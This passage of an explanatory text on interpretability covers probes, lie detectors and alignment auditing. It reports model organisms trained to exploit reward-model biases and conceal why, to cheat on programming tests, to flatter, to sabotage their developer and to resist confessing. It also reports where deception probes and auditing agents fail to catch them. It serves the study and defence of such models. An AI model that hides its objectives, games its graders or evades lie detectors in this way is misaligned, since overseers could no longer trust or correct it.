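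Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. Even the untrained network's activations carry some information about the moves, so the linear probe's error rate of 20.4% is little evidence that the trained network learned to represent the board. The second probe's result is much stronger evidence.

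Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The network plays both sides in turn, so black is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. Getting the colour from the ownership therefore requires an XOR with whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute. A poor probe result may mean only that the researchers chose labels for the wrong version of the property. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even for a single-layer network.

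Both groups then edited the board inside the network. They changed the activations so that the probe reported a different state for one square, and compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The errors in the table are legal moves missed plus illegal moves included, averaged over 1,000 cases:

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.68 | 0.12 |
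| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, giving a board that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc by adding the probe's direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc by adding the probe's direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. Damaging the activations at random would also change the moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right moves for a particular new board.

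An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues had to change the activations in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the flipped disc back.

The board representation doesn't fully explain the network's moves, either. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several mechanisms, including a simpler one for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

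### Answers that the output layer doesn't express

Activations can also contain an answer that the model can't yet put into words. *Learning to Read Out*, from October 2026, studied this in public checkpoints of Pythia. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The readout, the final table of weights, has one row for each token, and the model prefers "are" if

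h·(row for "are" − row for "is") > 0

The readout uses only one direction, the difference between its two rows, while a probe can be trained to use any direction. Suppose the activations are (0, 1) for plural subjects and (0, −1) for singular ones, and the difference between the rows is (1, 0). The dot product of the activations with this difference is zero in both cases, so the model is at chance, but a probe with w = (0, 1) is always right. If training changes the difference to (0.7, 0.7), the model gets both cases right with the same activations.

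At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe was nearly perfect on sentences of this kind, while the model's own choices were at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the result wasn't due to the wording or the fitting procedure. Readouts from other checkpoints also improved predictions on ordinary text. Combining Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats.

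They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the outputs, but the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Someone who dates an ability by when it appears in the model's outputs may therefore be measuring when the readout learned to express it. The gap is largest early in training, and the probes chose between only two options, so these results don't show how much a finished model knows but can't express.

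### Probes for deception

Many researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on arguments that models wrote for right and wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above seven billion and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Researchers usually measure such accuracy on data that resemble the probes' training data.

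The default probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.689 on ten other deception datasets. Probes trained on those datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose after seeing the results. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation between probes, and the choice of layer for less than 3%.

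A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it was trained to find. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on other data scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each test's own data scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations differed between honest and deceptive answers in all three tests, but along directions that the first probe hadn't learned.

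The most demanding evaluation so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models that had instructions to lie, and on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One of these, for example, assumes that the user is a woman and denies it when asked. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

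| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the detectors also flag 1% of the honest answers in these tests, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means they catch 71% of the lies, 0.65 means 31%, and 0.52 means 5%. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the choice of threshold, since the first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A language model that read the trained models' reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

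If lies are rare, even a better probe would produce mostly false alarms, like the error-prone judge in the last section. Cooney and colleagues rechecked an earlier probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected how its code set the alarm threshold, it caught 73.2% at the same false-alarm rate. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, only 7% of this probe's alarms would be real.

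### What deception probes detect

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives evidence that a deception probe may detect something other than lying. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers by Gemma 3 models almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe for the largest model scored 0.998 on these cases and 1.000 on the actual lies. It detected the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, whether or not the answer was false.

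Asking the 27-billion-weight model to answer like a pirate, a child or a robot reduced the same probe to chance. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, because a probe trained on some of these styles worked on others. The published figures point mainly to a different cause. On the four styles used for testing, the average AUROC was:

| Layer | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
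| 27 | No added styles | 0.485 |
| 34 | No added styles | 0.921 |
| 34 | Four other styles added | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement came with changing the layer. Someone who chooses a layer using only familiar data, where many layers score nearly 100%, can easily pick one that fails on unfamiliar data.

Better data would help, but it is hard to know which examples to label "deceptive". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give three reasons in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a liar may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what a model believes within a conversation, so a false answer may be sincere.

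Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs of some of their trained models indirectly, using tasks where the hidden belief would matter, such as French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of cases. This makes it more credible that such a model is lying when it denies knowing the user's gender, and it makes the probes' poor results on these models harder to dismiss.

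Probes are still useful where some errors are acceptable. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), they detect false answers from censored models effectively and with little compute, though asking the same model to judge its answer also works well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns, so a developer should test them on both. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors can contribute to audits alongside other methods but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

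### Several explanations for one network

A successful probe finds one direction that carries information about a property, but there may be many others. Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. They found about 20 such directions for deception in a model with three billion weights, and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. Removing a single direction may therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged even if the model uses the information.

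The same problem affects explanations of whole mechanisms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and others that several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. So an explanation can pass every test its proponents ran even though a different explanation would have passed them too.

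We can describe the hidden neurons of set 1 in the small XOR network in two ways. In the first section, they stood for two logical conditions, "both inputs are 0" and "not both are 1". We can also say that the network adds the inputs and checks whether the total is below one and whether it is below two. Both accounts fit every activation on the four possible inputs, so we need another input, such as (½, ½), to separate them. If the network adds, it should treat (½, ½) like a single 1, while the logical conditions don't cover fractional inputs. Each hidden neuron applies its curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, and (½, ½) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which produce the same activations. The network must therefore output 0.97 for all three, which matches the adding account.

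Sun and Toneva try to find out whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the two models can't be told apart this way. They first tried the method on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. All the models were at least 96% accurate, but the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

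The method also separated GPT-2 from Pythia models on a task that involves identifying who received an object in a sentence. The average score was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. But Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which parts of the models they could alter, so anyone applying the method to a new task would first have to find the circuit.

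## Checking the methods on models whose content is known

Researchers can't check an explanation of what an ordinary model has learned against a known answer. They can create a known answer by training a model to learn a particular fact, habit or objective, then asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. If investigators succeed with a tool and fail without it, this is evidence that the tool works, at least on models made this way.

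The planted content can be very simple. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to give clues about a secret word, such as "gold", without revealing it. A hidden objective is harder to find because it can produce many behaviors that seem unrelated.

### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the objective got into the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5:

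1. The researchers invented an academic paper from Oxford about the reward models that score answers during training. It lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model on a large body of text that included documents about this paper.
3. They then trained it, with example answers and reinforcement learning, to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

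The intended objective was to do whatever the model believes reward models score highly. The other five preferences test whether it learned this objective or just 47 separate habits, since only a model with the objective should act on them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. Unusual ways of sampling text also revealed information about the reward models' biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original figures. When the model had to write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of samples contained such information. When it had to continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving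 strangely, 11.4% did. For a 95% chance of at least one such sample, an investigator would need about 250 samples with the first method and 25 with the second.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that had previously succeeded in this game did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked partly by helping the auditors find those documents.

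Finding a suspicious document in a model's training data shows that the model could have learned its content, but not that it did. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026.

### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to read the objective from the activations with a natural-language autoencoder. One copy of the model under study turns an activation h into a text z, and a second copy turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. This formula doesn't require the text to be true, and the explanations sometimes mention things that aren't in the input.

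An automated auditor with this tool but no access to the training data identified the objective in 12–15% of its runs. Without the tool, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with a sparse autoencoder. If the runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, 20 runs give a 94% chance of at least one correct report, but a reader still has to work out which reports are correct.

The method has limits even on this model. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer included references to some of the habits but none to reward models. The tool mainly helped the auditor connect a known habit to its cause, and didn't help find more habits.

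Access to more data didn't always help either. Auditors that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than auditors that could search everything. The auditors with all the data mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected problems to start.

### AuditBench

Tests on one model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it and with documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. One trains the model to imitate answers with the confession removed. The other, KTO, also penalises the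 original confessions.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examines a model, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. With 16 runs per model, each set of tools had 896 runs:

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | How they work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes instructions and chats with the model | 35.5% |
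| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of the model's answer, has it write the user's next message, or gives it plain text to continue | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes many varied inputs for the agent | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | As above | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | As above | 58.0% |
| Petri | An automated auditor holds its own conversations with the model, and the agent reads the results | 30.9% |
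| Honesty steering | Adds a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers to the activations | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because the nine wrong ones carry no penalty. Flattery, for example, is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. The differences between tools are more informative than the absolute rates, since the same lenient rule applies to every tool.

The agents often used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents then wasted effort on these. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

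In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on a model that opposes AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. But the researchers had used the anti-regulation model while developing their tools, so the gains may be larger than they would be on a new model. A less ambiguous example involves a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The default agent rarely noticed this behavior, and no tool that uses activations helped. With user sampling and a helper, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

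*AuditBench* doesn't include probes. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, probes caught few of the lies that came from training. Another automated auditor, described in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by running hundreds of conversations in parallel. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 93%.

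### How the planting affects the result

The five *AuditBench* tools that use activations helped with only one of the four kinds of model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessions | Average effect of activation tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

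Honesty steering lowers these averages. In the top row it scored 11 points below conversation alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. But text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models.

The strength of the planted behaviour could explain some of these differences, because a frequent habit is easier to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for strength. They planted false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in small language models. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, which they adjusted until the quirk appeared about equally often. The quirks still differed greatly in how easily tools could find them, and no training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to find. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers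 worked them into the model's original training data, and harder still when a model picked them up from another model's answers.

Fine-tuning on a single topic leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 test models before and after fine-tuning, and the differences revealed the topic even on unrelated text. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible during fine-tuning to make such models more realistic.

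The usual training method may also concentrate the change in the weights. *AuditBench* used LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two narrow ones. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 64, the addition has about 1 million adjustable numbers instead of 67 million and can affect at most 64 independent directions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the strongest direction of each weight change. Such concentration is less surprising when the training method allows so few directions, and a habit learned in ordinary training may not be as compact.

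Planting content crudely can also make it harder to find. *Pando* (2026) uses models with planted decision rules, such as a rule for when to buy a car, to test whether interpretability tools reveal more than the models' answers do. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of these models had become worse at conversation and reasoned in an unnatural style. They retrained the models with a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens, which applies a model's readout to activations from earlier layers, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

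Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and had an automated auditor investigate 163 of them. Race biases were the easiest to find and age biases the hardest. The auditor did better in conversation with models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). The researchers argue that measures of realism, such as how much general ability a model retains, predict how visible its bias is, but the relation was inconsistent. Race bias was more visible in models that had kept more medical accuracy, while gender bias was less visible in models that had kept more conversational quality.

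They remedy this by moving a model's weights partway back in a straight line toward the original model's weights. In one example, going back a fifth of the way left the bias about as common as before, while medical accuracy and reasoning style moved closer to the original model's. They advise against mixing in general conversations because this made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. That conflicts with the advice to mix in unrelated data, and the better choice probably depends on whether the traces are in the activations or in the text.

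### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

The most direct test so far is discouraging for tools that read activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when they asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it did so in only 1 of 30.

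They collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. None of the methods tested (activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies.

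Karvonen and colleagues think planted content is easier to spot because it looks out of place. An auditor looking for a model's secret word can search for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the `randomNum` example, the cause is already in the prompt, so seeing "max" and "min" in the activations adds little. The auditor needs the link between the names and the mistake. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

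One reply is that predicting an edit's effect is a different task from proposing an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues answer that another model could guess the causes in the published examples from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the case for the tool, but a plausible guess still needs evidence, and the autoencoder gave the researchers a reason to check this guess.

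The experiment also excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because they could carry out the edit or approximate it. Its results therefore don't count against experiments that intervene on activations, such as those on Othello. For many ordinary behaviours, editing the prompt and counting the results is the better method. Tools that read activations matter most when no simple edit can answer the question, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour.

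Auditors in these games also usually know that there is something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including harmless models. Its auditor received five models, three of which had learned to work against Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly, a result that guessing by coin toss would produce once in 32 tries. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging hid it, as an average loss hides rare behaviour.

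These models did not hide what they had learned. In practice, harmful models are probably also much rarer than three in five, so a larger share of an audit's flags would be false alarms, as with the lie detectors in the last section.

A tool's success on a planted behaviour is weak evidence that it will work on an ordinary model. Failure is more informative, provided the planting hasn't damaged the model and the auditor used the tool properly. Developers who want to rely on a tool should test it on behaviours planted in several ways and on untouched models, and then on natural behaviours whose causes they can check by experiment.

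### An audit record for one claim

The open replication of Anthropic's reward-model experiment is a good example for a written record because the published evidence covers the model's data, outputs and activations. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B on the invented documents. They then trained it to prefer answers that applied more of the listed preferences, leaving five out of this stage, and finally trained it to resist questions about its objective. The claim is that the finished model has odd habits, such as recommending films and using needless decimals, because it aims to please reward models.

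| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama had these habits already | Some, such as comparison lists, are common in chatbots | Acting on the preferences became more frequent during training | Not enough on its own |
| The model learned separate habits | Training rewarded many preferences individually | It also acted more often on the five left out | Not enough on its own |
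| It imitates the AI models in the documents | The documents describe all the preferences, including those five | Nothing decisive | Not excluded |
| It aims to please reward models | It acts on the five left-out preferences, and before the last stage it blamed its habits on reward models | Imitation predicts both of these too | Supported but not established |

The record should also include a sparse autoencoder feature that was active both when the model applied a preference and when it processed the invented documents, which suggests that the model connects the two. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, and its activity alone doesn't show that the model uses it to choose answers.

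A report should also include searches that found nothing. After the last stage, 100 automated interrogations and 100 samples from each of the two unusual sampling methods almost never revealed the model's objective. This isn't evidence against the claim, because the same methods had worked before that stage, which was meant to make them fail.

The researchers know which documents and answers they used to train the model, but they still don't know whether it learned an aim from them or learned to imitate them.

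A further experiment could help distinguish a model that aims to please reward models from one that imitates the documents. An auditor could ask for 100 recipes after telling the model that new reward models penalise chocolate, and another 100 after telling it that restaurant critics do. The message about critics is a control, because any complaint about chocolate might make a model leave it out. If the model aims to please reward models, chocolate should appear less often after the message about reward models than after the one about critics. A difference of 20 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. If there is no difference, the model may be imitating the documents, or it may have the aim but not believe the message.
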